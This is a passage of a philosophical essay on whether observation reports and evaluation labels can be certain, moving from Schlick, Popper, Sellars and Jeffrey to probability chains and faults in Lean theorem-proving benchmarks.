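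Neurath has a partial defence, since his machine sorts reports that people have made, and nobody has reported a visit to the distant star. But a storyteller could write such reports, complete with names and times, and they would be no better as evidence than testimony in a novel. Schlick therefore seems right that the origin of a report matters. This does not show that any report has to be certain, because a report from a witness who looked is better evidence than one from a storyteller who never looked, even if the witness may have been mistaken.

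### Certain for a moment

Schlick thought some observation statements were certain. If every book and teacher agreed but contradicted what he saw, he wrote, he would keep his own observations and regard everyone else as dreaming fools. The statements he had in mind were those people can make at the moment of observing something, such as "here now blue", "here now pain" or "here two black points coincide". He called such a statement a *Konstatierung*, or affirmation. He did not want to rely on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which he considered empty and unable to support anything.

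Schlick argued that observation reports such as "here now blue" are certain by comparing them with other statements. To know that all bachelors are unmarried, a person only has to understand the words. But a person can understand "it rained in Vienna yesterday" without knowing whether it is true. "Here now blue" is also about the world, but "here" and "now" have a meaning only together with an act of pointing or attending to something. A woman who understands the sentence must therefore be attending to what is in front of her, and in doing so she also finds out whether the sentence is true. Schlick therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether she might be mistaken.

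This certainty lasts only while she is attending. Schlick contrasts "here now blue" with the record "M. S. perceived blue", followed by a date in April 1934, a time and a place. The record is a hypothesis, because its author may have got the date wrong or lied. Writing down the affirmation would not help, since "here" and "now" no longer refer to anything on paper. By the time anyone begins to reason from an affirmation, only a memory or a note of it is left.

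Affirmations therefore cannot be the base of science, but Schlick thought they could be the end of a test. Suppose a theory predicts that an astronomer who points her telescope in a certain direction at a certain time will see a point of light on the cross hairs. She looks, sees it, and feels the satisfaction of having guessed correctly. Her affirmation has completed the test, even if nobody ever draws a conclusion from it. Schlick called affirmations absolute fixed points and wrote that "it gives us joy to reach them, even if we cannot stand upon them".

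The word "blue" raises a problem for this account, much as "pain" did for McGrew's, because the speaker could apply it to a patch that is really turquoise. Schlick says that someone who misinterprets the words in a definitional truth still knows the status of the statement as she understood it. He could say the same here, and the speaker's affirmation would remain certain. But she would no longer know whether it was about blue, as the prediction was.

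An affirmation also cannot end a test by itself. The astronomer has to remember what the theory predicted and rely on having set the telescope correctly, and she could be wrong about either. "The prediction came true" is therefore a hypothesis even while she is looking. Schlick thought the question of foundations was about whether her satisfaction is legitimate. What she knows for certain, if anything, is not enough to settle that question.

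### Accepting reports by decision

Popper (1959, translated from work of 1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, describes how scientists test theories against basic statements, which assert that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time. "There is a raven in this room" is a basic statement, and it describes the raven rather than anyone's experience of it. Popper saw no advantage in retreating from "this table is white" to "I see that this table is white", since other people can check the table more easily than they can check what someone sees.

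On Popper's account, scientists accept a basic statement by decision, usually when they agree on it and see no point in testing it further. If they disagree, they go on testing, and in principle they could do so for ever. Popper wrote that someone who decides that scientific statements need no further test "retires from the game". He compared science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles when these are firm enough to carry the building for the time being, although they have not reached rock.

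Popper welcomed Neurath's view that scientists can reject reports, but thought it needed rules. Without them, anyone could save any theory by deleting the reports that contradicted it. Under Popper's rules, scientists may not dismiss a repeatable experiment just by doubting the experimenter's competence, but have to produce a counter-experiment. He also held that a few stray reports do not refute a theory. Scientists should reject it only after they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and the hypothesis describing that effect has itself passed tests. For example, one odd clock reading would not refute the pendulum law, but a delay that any laboratory could reproduce might.

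Popper held that an experience can cause a scientist to accept a basic statement but can no more justify it than thumping the table can. This is hard to believe. If seeing a raven gave people no reason to think a raven was there, ten people who had seen it would be no better as witnesses than ten who had thumped the table. As the number plate example showed, agreement is evidence only when each witness does better than chance. Popper's procedure seems to depend on observers being fairly reliable about ravens and clocks, though it does not require them to be certain.

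### What a report presupposes

Sellars's 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* gave the best-known argument against the kind of foundations Schlick wanted. The philosopher Tyler Burge called the essay "the most influential paper of the period", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. Sellars argued against what he called the given, which is supposed to be knowledge that people have without inferring it or needing any other knowledge, and that they can use to settle every other question of fact.

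He began with the theory of sense data. According to this theory, someone who sees a red tomato is directly aware of a red patch, and would be aware of it even if the tomato were a hallucination. Sellars asked whether being aware of the patch is a way of knowing something. If it is only a relation to a thing, as Russell held acquaintance to be, then it is not knowledge, because people know facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. To know that fact, however, a person seems to need the concept of red. Sellars put the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

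1. A person who senses a red patch knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. People do not have to learn how to sense such patches.
3. People do have to learn how to know facts of the form "this is red".

Someone who rejects the first claim can still say that knowledge requires sensing, but not that sensing is knowledge. Rejecting the second would separate sense data from the itches, tickles and after-images that were supposed to be everyday examples of them, since babies have sensations without learning to. Rejecting the third would mean that people can classify things without having learned to, which most empiricists deny.

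Saying "this looks green" instead of "this is green" seems to rely on less, but it still requires the concept of being green, as Sellars argued in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1956), a reprinted part of the same essay. In a car park with yellow lamps, a driver could say that a car looks green without committing herself to its being green. But to have the concept of being green, she must know something about the conditions in which people can tell a thing's colour by looking, and so she needs many other concepts as well.

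According to Sellars, a report such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if it is a reliable sign that something green is there and the speaker knows that it is reliable. A thermometer meets only the first condition. If Sellars is right, nobody can know any fact by observation without also knowing general facts about what is a reliable sign of what.

This looks circular, because people learn which things are signs of others by observing them. Sellars answered that a child can say "green" at the right moments for years before this counts as knowledge. Once she understands that such remarks are reliable, she can remember those earlier occasions and cite them as evidence, although what she said then did not yet count as knowledge.

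These arguments leave defenders of the given with a dilemma. If an experience has no conceptual content, so it presents nothing as red or as a table, it is hard to see how it could be a reason to believe one thing rather than another. If it does have conceptual content, then having it depends on other knowledge. Sellars also applied this reasoning to Schlick's affirmations. To follow the rule for using "blue", a speaker must already be aware that something blue is there. The affirmation then gets its authority from this earlier, wordless awareness, which would have to guarantee itself.

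Sellars thought observation has a special role, because other claims about the world rest on observation reports. But he thought the reports also rest, in a different way, on general knowledge. In his view, science is rational because it "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once", much as Neurath's sailors repair their ship plank by plank while at sea.

### Replies on behalf of the given

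Sellars assumed that only a justified belief can justify another belief. In *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, Vinci (2017) reports that some foundationalists think Sellars's whole case rests on this assumption, and finds some plausibility in the charge. Without the assumption, the part of the dilemma about experiences without conceptual content is much weaker. A woman's headache is not a belief and needs no justification, but it may justify her belief that her head hurts.

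Vinci also finds a gap in the argument from the three claims. A philosopher in Russell's tradition could reject the third claim by saying that people are acquainted with facts, including the fact that a patch is red, before they have learned to judge or classify anything. The argument does not show that this is a mistake. Vinci thinks Sellars's real case against this view comes from an earlier paper and depends on treating "she sees that the patch is red" as more basic than "she sees the patch". Defenders of acquaintance have no obvious reason to accept this.

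Vinci also suggests that the statement "there is something with such-and-such properties" does not classify any particular thing, so the argument does not apply to it. This suggestion seems less promising, because someone who judges that there is something red in front of her still needs the concept of red.

One can also accept what Sellars says about concepts but deny that it tells us much about reasons. A child has to learn many words before she can say that her knee hurts, but she does not infer the pain from anything she learned with them. Sellars's requirement that she know her reports are reliable is close to the second clause of the Principle of Inferential Justification, and it has the same difficulty with children.

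These replies may well show that experience can justify beliefs without support from other beliefs. They are less useful for showing that reports can be certain, because the woman's headache may be over by the time anyone relies on her report.

### The line in the log

The first of the four claims about the coding task was that the log reads PASS. When the evaluator opens the log, she may have the kind of moment Schlick described and think "here now the word PASS". But the line in the file differs from that moment, because it was there before she looked and her colleagues can read it next week.

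The line is a report in Neurath's sense, although it would have to name a script as the observer. Written out in full, it would have the same layers as Otto's report: at 14:02 the script wrote that at 14:01 it had registered that at 14:00 the program passed the tests. Each layer can be wrong while the others are right. For instance, the script may have registered the result correctly before another job overwrote the line.

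The script also resembles Carnap's weather machine with words painted on the disks. Many test programs signal success with the number 0, which a reader obviously needs to know the convention to understand. A script that prints PASS depends on a convention just as much, but the English word makes this easy to forget.

The evaluator can still use the line as Popper's scientists use a basic statement, accepting it until someone has a reason to doubt it. If a second log from the same run reads FAIL, she, like Kalon's readers, cannot accept both. She can then rerun the tests and watch the screen. Once she writes down what she saw, her colleagues will have another report they could check.

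## Must a claim that says more be less certain?

Carnap's more cautious translation of the foreigner's "re" is right more often than "it is raining", but it tells a listener less about the weather. Descartes made a similar exchange when he stopped claiming that there was a fire and claimed only that he felt heat. Certainty and content may not always work against each other, though these examples and a theorem of probability seem to show that they do.

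### The theorem

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The theorem is that if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), where P stands for probability. For example, "it will rain on Tuesday afternoon" entails "it will rain this week". Suppose there is a 20% chance of rain on Tuesday afternoon, and a 50% chance that Tuesday afternoon stays dry but it rains at some other time in the week. The probability of rain this week is then 70%. In general,

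P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and since no probability is negative, B is at least as probable as A.

The theorem applies to labels too. Suppose each of the 14 types of Martian terrain in Högberg and colleagues' example belongs to only one of the 5 coarser classes. Then whenever a type label is right, the label for its class is also right, so the class label is at least as likely to be right as the type label.

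Popper measured the content of a claim as 1 − P(A), so less probable claims have more content. In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap also used −log₂ P(A), which gives the content in bits. The claim that a fair coin will land heads has probability 1/2, so its content is 1/2 on Popper's measure and 1 bit on the other. The claim that it will land heads twice running has probability 1/4, so its content is 3/4 or 2 bits. On both measures, "it will rain or it won't" has no content and a contradiction has the most, so a claim needs more than content to be worth making. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories with a lot of content cannot also be looking for probable ones.

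These measures can rank any two claims, even if neither entails the other, but only because they define content as improbability. By that definition, "Ticket 40,817 will win the lottery" has far more content than "it will rain on Tuesday afternoon", but it doesn't help someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### Claims that do not entail one another

None of the four claims about the calendar program, from "the log reads PASS" to "the model can repair software", entails another, so the theorem does not rank them.

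The claim that says more can even be the more probable one. Suppose the evaluator knows that the script often tests an old copy of the program by mistake, so she reads the model's repair herself, sees that it handles leap years correctly, and runs the calendar through 29 February in several years. She might reasonably assign 70% probability to "the program passed these tests" and 95% to "the program fixes the bug".

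The theorem does apply if she joins the two claims. "The program passed these tests and fixes the bug" entails both of its parts, so its probability cannot be more than 70%. But if she only wants to know whether the bug is gone, she doesn't need the combined claim.

Claims about the bug or the model are usually less certain than the claim that the log reads "PASS", because the evaluator often has only the log and must rely on assumptions that link it to the bug or the model. Someone with other evidence does not need these assumptions.

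### Before and after a check

The theorem compares the probabilities one person assigns at one time, and checking can change them. The smallest prime factor of 8051 must be one of the 24 primes up to 89, or 8051 itself if it is prime. Someone who treats these 25 answers as equally likely assigns a 4% probability to the factor being 83 and a 96% probability to 8051 not being prime.

Then somebody suggests that 8051 = 83 × 97. They can check this in a minute, since 83 × 100 is 8300, 83 × 3 is 249, and the difference is 8051. They can also check it another way:

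8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

After this they can be nearly certain of the factors. The theorem still holds, because "8051 is not prime" follows from the factorisation and so is at least as probable. But both probabilities are now close to 100%, so the more specific claim is almost as certain as the less specific one.

Strictly speaking, the laws of probability give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1 from the start, so these figures describe the confidence of someone who has not yet done the sum. Ordinary facts work the same way without this complication. The claim that the top card of a shuffled pack is the seven of clubs has a probability of 1 in 52 until someone turns the card over and sees that it is.

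A claim's content has to be measured against what a person knew before checking it. "The top card is the seven of clubs" has a content of about 5.7 bits for someone who has not seen the card. If that person looked and then recalculated, the content would drop to almost nothing, although the claim would still rule out 51 cards. A label can therefore have plenty of content for people who have not checked it and be nearly certain for those who have. The difficulty for evaluators is that many labels cannot be checked easily. No check as quick as a multiplication can establish that a model can repair software.

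### How precise should an estimate be?

People who cannot check an answer have to choose between a safe one and a precise one. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In one of the questions, described in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), participants saw two estimates of the number of members of the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. 90% said "140–150" was the better estimate, although only "50–300" included the correct number.

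Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which depends on the width of the interval. They measure error as (t − m)/g, where t is the true answer, m is the middle of the interval and g is its width. An estimate of 120–140 has an error of 29/20, or about 1.5, while 130–132 has an error of 28/2, or 14. The midpoints miss by almost the same distance, but the narrower estimate implies a precision that its author did not have. In the original question, "50–300" has a much smaller error than "140–150", but participants seem to have preferred "140–150" because it was so much more precise.

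A study in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) suggests another explanation. Participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides for an estimate and later learned the true figure. They then chose which aide they would rather consult in future. Someone who answers "140–150" probably knows something about the United Nations, whereas someone who answers "50–300" may know nothing, so even a senator who cared only about getting true answers might go back to the aide who said "140–150". Even so, "140–150" would be a bad ground-truth label, because an evaluator using it would mark the correct answer, 159, as wrong.

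In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster mainly studied how people choose the width of their own estimates, using 42 general-knowledge questions such as the height of Mount Everest. In one study, 44 students answered each question by marking an interval on one of several scales, some coarse and some fine, as if a friend had asked them in conversation. Their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time. Another 43 students had to give intervals that they were 95% sure of, but these were not significantly wider and contained the truth only 43% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, a typical student in this group would have had to make the intervals 17 times as wide.

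Yaniv and Foster think that people use the width of an interval to show roughly how large an error to expect, without meaning that the truth almost certainly lies inside it. Overconfidence might also explain the result for the students who had to be 95% sure. Under either explanation, anyone using experts' interval estimates as ground truth should not assume that the intervals contain the true values.

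### Which guess is best?

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) develop a theory of this trade-off in *Good Guesses*. In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Of earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" is an odd guess, even though it is more probable than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, even though it is slightly more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%).

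Someone who cared only about being right would always guess "one of the four". They would also be happy to predict that some country will win the World Cup, an example from *Guessing as compression*. Dorst and Mandelkern instead score a guess as

P × J^Q,

where P is its probability and Q is the share of the possible answers that it rules out. J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser values an informative answer. With J = 5, the scores are:

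| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 1.27 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 1.52 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.32 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

"Yale or Harvard" is the best guess for any J between 2.80 and 10.25. Above 10.25, "Yale" is best, and below 1.67, "one of the four" is best. Under the formula, "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more probable, so it scores higher whatever the value of J.

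The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different formula in 1967, for beliefs rather than guesses. As Dorst and Mandelkern present it, an answer's score is P − qk/n, where P is its probability, k is how many of the n possible answers it leaves open, and q is a measure of boldness between 0 and 1. They object that the formula can rank a contradiction above a sensible answer. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" scores 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76, while "he will and he won't" always scores 0. This is awkward, but the contradiction never ranks first, because "no" scores at least 0.12. The objection therefore counts against Levi's formula more as an account of how people rank guesses, which is what Dorst and Mandelkern want, than as an account of what to believe.

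No formula of this kind can determine how much people should value informativeness, because that depends on what they need the answer for. An annotator who cannot tell whether a photograph shows a fox or a dog could write "fox or dog". This label is less likely to be wrong than "dog", and it would be good enough for evaluating a system that only has to separate mammals from birds. But if the system has to distinguish foxes from dogs, the evaluator could not use the label to check whether "dog" was the right answer.

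### Right by definition

People cannot be wrong about what they have decided a word means, so stipulation might seem to provide certainty without any need to check. The best-known example is the standard metre, a platinum-iridium bar near Paris whose length defined the metre from 1889 to 1960. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* that one could say neither that the standard metre was one metre long nor that it was not. He meant that the bar had a special role as the standard against which people measured everything else.

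Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that the people who introduced the metre used the bar to pick out a certain length, and that the bar might have had a different length, for instance if someone had heated it. "The bar is one metre long" is therefore a contingent truth, but the people who fixed the unit knew it without measuring anything.

Descartes was looking for certain knowledge of a contingent truth, but this example would not have helped him much. The people who fixed the unit already knew that the bar was as long as it was, and gained only a name for that length. They could not work out from it whether a particular table would fit through a particular door. To find out, someone has to compare both with the bar or a copy of it, and can misread the marks. Since 1960, scientists have defined the metre by properties of light, so anyone who now measures the bar could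 find that it is not exactly a metre long.

The physicist Percy Bridgman took definition much further. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure pressure. He came to think that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). People measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. For Bridgman, these were strictly two concepts of length. He allowed scientists to use one name for both if the two methods gave the same numbers wherever both methods could be used.

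An evaluator could follow Bridgman and define "skill at repairing software" as passing a particular set of tests. "The model has this skill" would then mean only that its programs passed the tests, and would be as certain as that claim, which could itself be false. A company deciding whether to let the model maintain its payroll system would still want to know whether it can repair software in the ordinary sense.

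Bridgman's condition for giving two procedures the same name is useful, even though, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as extreme and outmoded. Evaluators can compare test results with experienced programmers' verdicts on the same repairs. If the two often disagree, they have found a problem they would have missed by defining skill as passing the tests.

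### Proof as ground truth

Proof is more promising than definition because it can establish something that nobody knew. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a component called the kernel checks the proofs. To test an AI system, researchers give it a statement in Lean and count the problem as solved if the kernel accepts its proof. An accepted proof almost certainly establishes the statement, although the kernel could in principle have a fault. The statement can be a deep theorem, so a label can be nearly certain without being trivial.

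But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement. The problem usually starts out in ordinary language, and a person or a language model has to translate it. This translation is a linking assumption, like the dictionary for Carnap's weather machine. If it is wrong, the proof may be valid but prove a different statement from the one intended.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checks also produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many of the versions contain the same problems, and more than half of the 398 cases came from a single benchmark, so these numbers are not error rates.

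Some faults come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean also defines 2 / 0 as 0. A translator who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks right but means something different. Other statements have assumptions that contradict each other. In one combinatorics problem, the assumptions ruled out a certain sequence having any period smaller than N, but it was trivial to prove in Lean that it had such a period. That period was presumably zero, since shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a system could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

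Sometimes the original problem is wrong, so even a perfect translation of it would be false. One benchmark problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. But x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation, and they give u = 1, so the left-hand side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The problem has swapped x and u. In the correct version, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, the left-hand side is 1 for this solution, which matches n = 0.

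A translation can also change the task. Many competition problems ask for a number, but the formal version may include the answer, so the system only has to prove it correct. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes two ways to repair such mismatches in miniF2F, a set of 488 problems. One removes the answer from the formal statement, and the other adds it to the informal statement. Both make the translation faithful, but only the first tests whether a system can find the answer as well as prove it.

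These faults can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. Other faults make a problem easier than it should be. Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database. But the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

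The kernel cannot check whether a translation matches the informal problem, because the informal problem is not written in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models instead, on 92 problems whose faults people had already identified. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people still had to review them.

Human experts can misjudge translations as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give another example, a textbook exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space. It asks for a proof that some subspace has the same image under the map as the whole space but shares only the zero vector with the null space, the set of vectors that the map sends to zero. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and the researchers write that the theorem needs this condition. The condition seems unnecessary, because any complement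 of the null space has the required properties, and by the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept, every subspace has a complement even in infinite dimensions. The translation is more general than the exercise, but it is still true.

Two people could translate the same problem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. Their agreement would be evidence that the translations are correct, but it would count for less if both people had misread the problem in the same way.

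The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let a proof-search command report success without the kernel's usual check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs claimed for the system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking program called comparator. Lean's public leaderboard uses comparator to verify solutions automatically, but new problems go through a review before being added to the benchmark.

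A formal proof still leaves much less to doubt than an ordinary one. In 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted that a public repository held formal versions in Lean 4. A mathematician who doubts one of the formal proofs can run it through Lean. She still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem to find out whether the proof solves it. This takes expertise but is usually far less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

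## Can uncertain evidence justify anything?

Most labels, such as the claim that a photograph shows a fox, can't be verified by a proof checker like Lean's kernel, so they are at best probably right. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that merely probable evidence could never be enough. "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain," he wrote in 1946. If he was right, an evaluator whose evidence is all fallible cannot even call her conclusions probable.

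### Lewis against Reichenbach

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) trace Lewis's argument to a 1929 book. Lewis held that calling a claim probable means that it is probable given some evidence. If that evidence is only probable, it needs evidence of its own, and so on. He thought the chain had to end in something certain. His candidate was the given, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* describes as the immediate data of sense, before anyone interprets them.

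Lewis's reason was arithmetical. Suppose driving tonight has a 90% chance of being dangerous if the road is icy, the road has a 90% chance of being icy if it rains and then freezes, and so on down the chain. Lewis multiplied these probabilities, so two steps give 81%, ten give 35%, twenty give 12%, and an endless chain gives zero. But some claims clearly have a probability above zero, so he concluded that every chain of evidence must end in a certainty.

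Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, disputed this with Lewis for more than twenty years. They debated it for the last time at a symposium in December 1951, and their papers appeared in 1952. Reichenbach called Lewis's thesis "just one of those fallacies in which probability theory is so rich". Driving can be dangerous even if there is no ice, and Lewis had left this possibility out. The full formula for a claim A and its evidence B is

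P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B).

If the chance of ice is 90%, and driving is 90% likely to be dangerous with ice and 20% likely to be dangerous without it, the probability that driving is dangerous is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 83%.

Bertrand Russell had made the same mistake in a 1948 book, and admitted it within weeks when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis was harder to persuade. He doubted that the extra term would keep the probability of a long chain above zero, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. He wrote that probabilities cannot support one another and that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat". Reichenbach died in 1953 and seems never to have answered.

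### Fading foundations

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the missing proof. Take a chain in which each claim has probability 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.2 if it is false. Then

P(first) = 0.9 × P(second) + 0.2 × (1 − P(second)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(second).

The second claim depends on the third in the same way, so

P(first) = 0.2 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.7 × P(third)) = 0.34 + 0.49 × P(third).

Each further step multiplies the influence of the last claim by 0.7, so after n steps it is 0.7ⁿ. Meanwhile the other part of the sum grows towards 2/3, which is the only value of p for which p = 0.2 + 0.7p. For a chain of n steps,

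P(first) = 2/3 + 0.7ⁿ × (P(last) − 2/3).

| Steps | Lewis's product | P(first) if the last claim is true | P(first) if the last claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 83% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 35% | 68% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 67% |

After 13 steps, changing the last claim from false to true raises the probability of the first by less than one percentage point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect fading foundations. In one of their own examples, a bacterium has a trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if not. With a hundred generations between a bacterium and its earliest known ancestor, the bacterium's chance of having the trait is 80.1% if that ancestor had it and 79.6% if not.

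If each claim depends only on the next one, Lewis's product is the probability that every claim in the chain is true, given that the last one is. But the driver wants to know whether the road is dangerous, and it can be dangerous even if several of her reasons are wrong.

Lewis's arithmetic is also right for some chains. If ten couriers hand a parcel along and each has a 90% chance of passing it on, the parcel arrives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The second term is zero here because the parcel cannot arrive unless every courier passes it on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability without certainty*, accept that Lewis's reasoning suits some situations but argue that Reichenbach's is the general case. If a claim has some chance of being true when its evidence is true, and some chance when its evidence is false, it must have some chance overall.

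The influence of the last claim does not always shrink to zero as the chain grows. If each claim were true exactly when the next one was, as with perfect copies of a document, 0.7 would become 1 and the last claim would settle the first at any distance. Some influence can also remain if the links get close to this perfect match quickly enough along the chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg construct one such chain, in which changing the last claim from false to true raises the probability of the first by more than 50 percentage points, however long the chain is.

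### The weight on the links

In an endless chain with these numbers, the first claim has a probability of 2/3 whatever lies at the other end. But if the 0.9 should have been 0.95, that probability is 4/5. So the result of a long chain depends heavily on the probabilities in its links and hardly at all on the last claim.

A foundationalist can reply that this replaces one basic belief with many, since every link comes with two probabilities that somebody has to know. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that the links are a different kind of claim, because they state what to expect if something else is true without asserting that anything is true. People can also question the links in turn. The links also connect a chain to the world. Biologists can find the two probabilities for the bacteria by counting. A fairy tale in which the power to turn princes into frogs passes from mother to daughter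 has the same structure, but no counts to support its probabilities.

But the counts are observation reports, with the same layers as Otto's report about the table, and it is natural to see them as a new foundation. Roche argues in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support* that the mathematics does not conflict with foundationalism, and that foundationalists can accept infinite chains. He seems right about modest foundationalism, which never required certainty. The proof does defeat Lewis's argument that the probabilities would fall to zero without a certain base.

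Fading does little to help an evaluator, who wants her conclusion to depend on what she observed. If a model's skill were equally probable whether the log read PASS or FAIL, reading the log would be pointless. The four claims about the calendar program have only three links between them, so the log still affects the conclusion. Suppose each link has the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and the evaluator is 95% sure that the log reads PASS. The probability that the model can repair software is then 76.4%. Becoming certain about the log would raise it to 78.1%. She would gain more, reaching 80.4%, if she instead increased the 0.9 in the link between fixing this bug and being able to repair software to 0.95, perhaps by choosing a bug that only a skilled programmer could fix.

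### A cloth by candlelight

Reichenbach's formula relates a person's probabilities at one time. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey turned it into a rule for changing them. The usual rule, conditioning, applies when someone becomes certain of evidence E. Her new probability for A should then be her old probability for A given E.

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, objects that people often learn something without becoming certain of any sentence that sums it up. He writes that "the senses are not telegraph lines" that carry ready-made sentences into the mind. For example, a listener knows that the actor on a recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and thinks them about equally likely. She hears the voice and becomes 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound gave her good reason to change her mind, but she cannot describe it and would not recognise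 someone else's description of it.

Jeffrey's rule allows for this. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one is true. If an experience changes their probabilities from P to P′, the new probability of any other claim A is

P′(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) P′(Eᵢ).

In words, she takes the old probability of A given each possibility, weights it by that possibility's new probability, and adds the results.

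His best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. A buyer in a shop glances at a cloth that could be green, blue or violet, and wants to know whether it is cotton. She knows roughly how much of the shop's cloth in each colour is cotton. The numbers here are invented.

| Colour | Probability before the glance | Probability after the glance | Chance of cotton if it is this colour |
|---|---|---|---|
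| Green | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Blue | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| Violet | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Before the glance, the probability that the cloth is cotton is 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.04, or 60%. After it, the probability is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.805.

The glance has made cotton more likely, although she is not certain of the colour. If she took the cloth outside and saw for certain that it was green, the rule would give 90%, just as ordinary conditioning would.

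Jeffrey claims that the rule is right exactly when a condition he calls rigidity holds. The experience may change the probabilities of the colours, but not the chance of cotton given each colour. If the candle also showed a silky sheen, the buyer should lower the figures in the last column too, and 80.5% would be too high.

Annotators could record their doubts in the same way. Someone who thinks a photograph probably shows a dog but might show a fox could write "80% dog, 20% fox" instead of choosing one. If the system answers "dog", the evaluator counts 0.8 of a correct answer. Over many photographs, these fractions add up to the expected number of correct answers, provided the annotator's percentages are sound.

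Jeffrey's view is called radical probabilism, or "probability all the way down". Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) add in *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)* that more data never turn a probability into a certainty either, unless they logically exclude every alternative.

### Where do the new probabilities come from?

Jeffrey's rule starts from the buyer's new probabilities for the colours and does not determine what they should be. The same glance could have left her 80% or 30% sure of green, and the rule would have applied equally well in either case.

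The experience alone cannot determine the numbers, because its effect depends on what the person already believes. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who knows that a tablecloth is green but is unsure about the lighting. Looking at the cloth may directly affect only her view of the lighting. Someone who knows the lighting but not the colour would learn about the colour instead.

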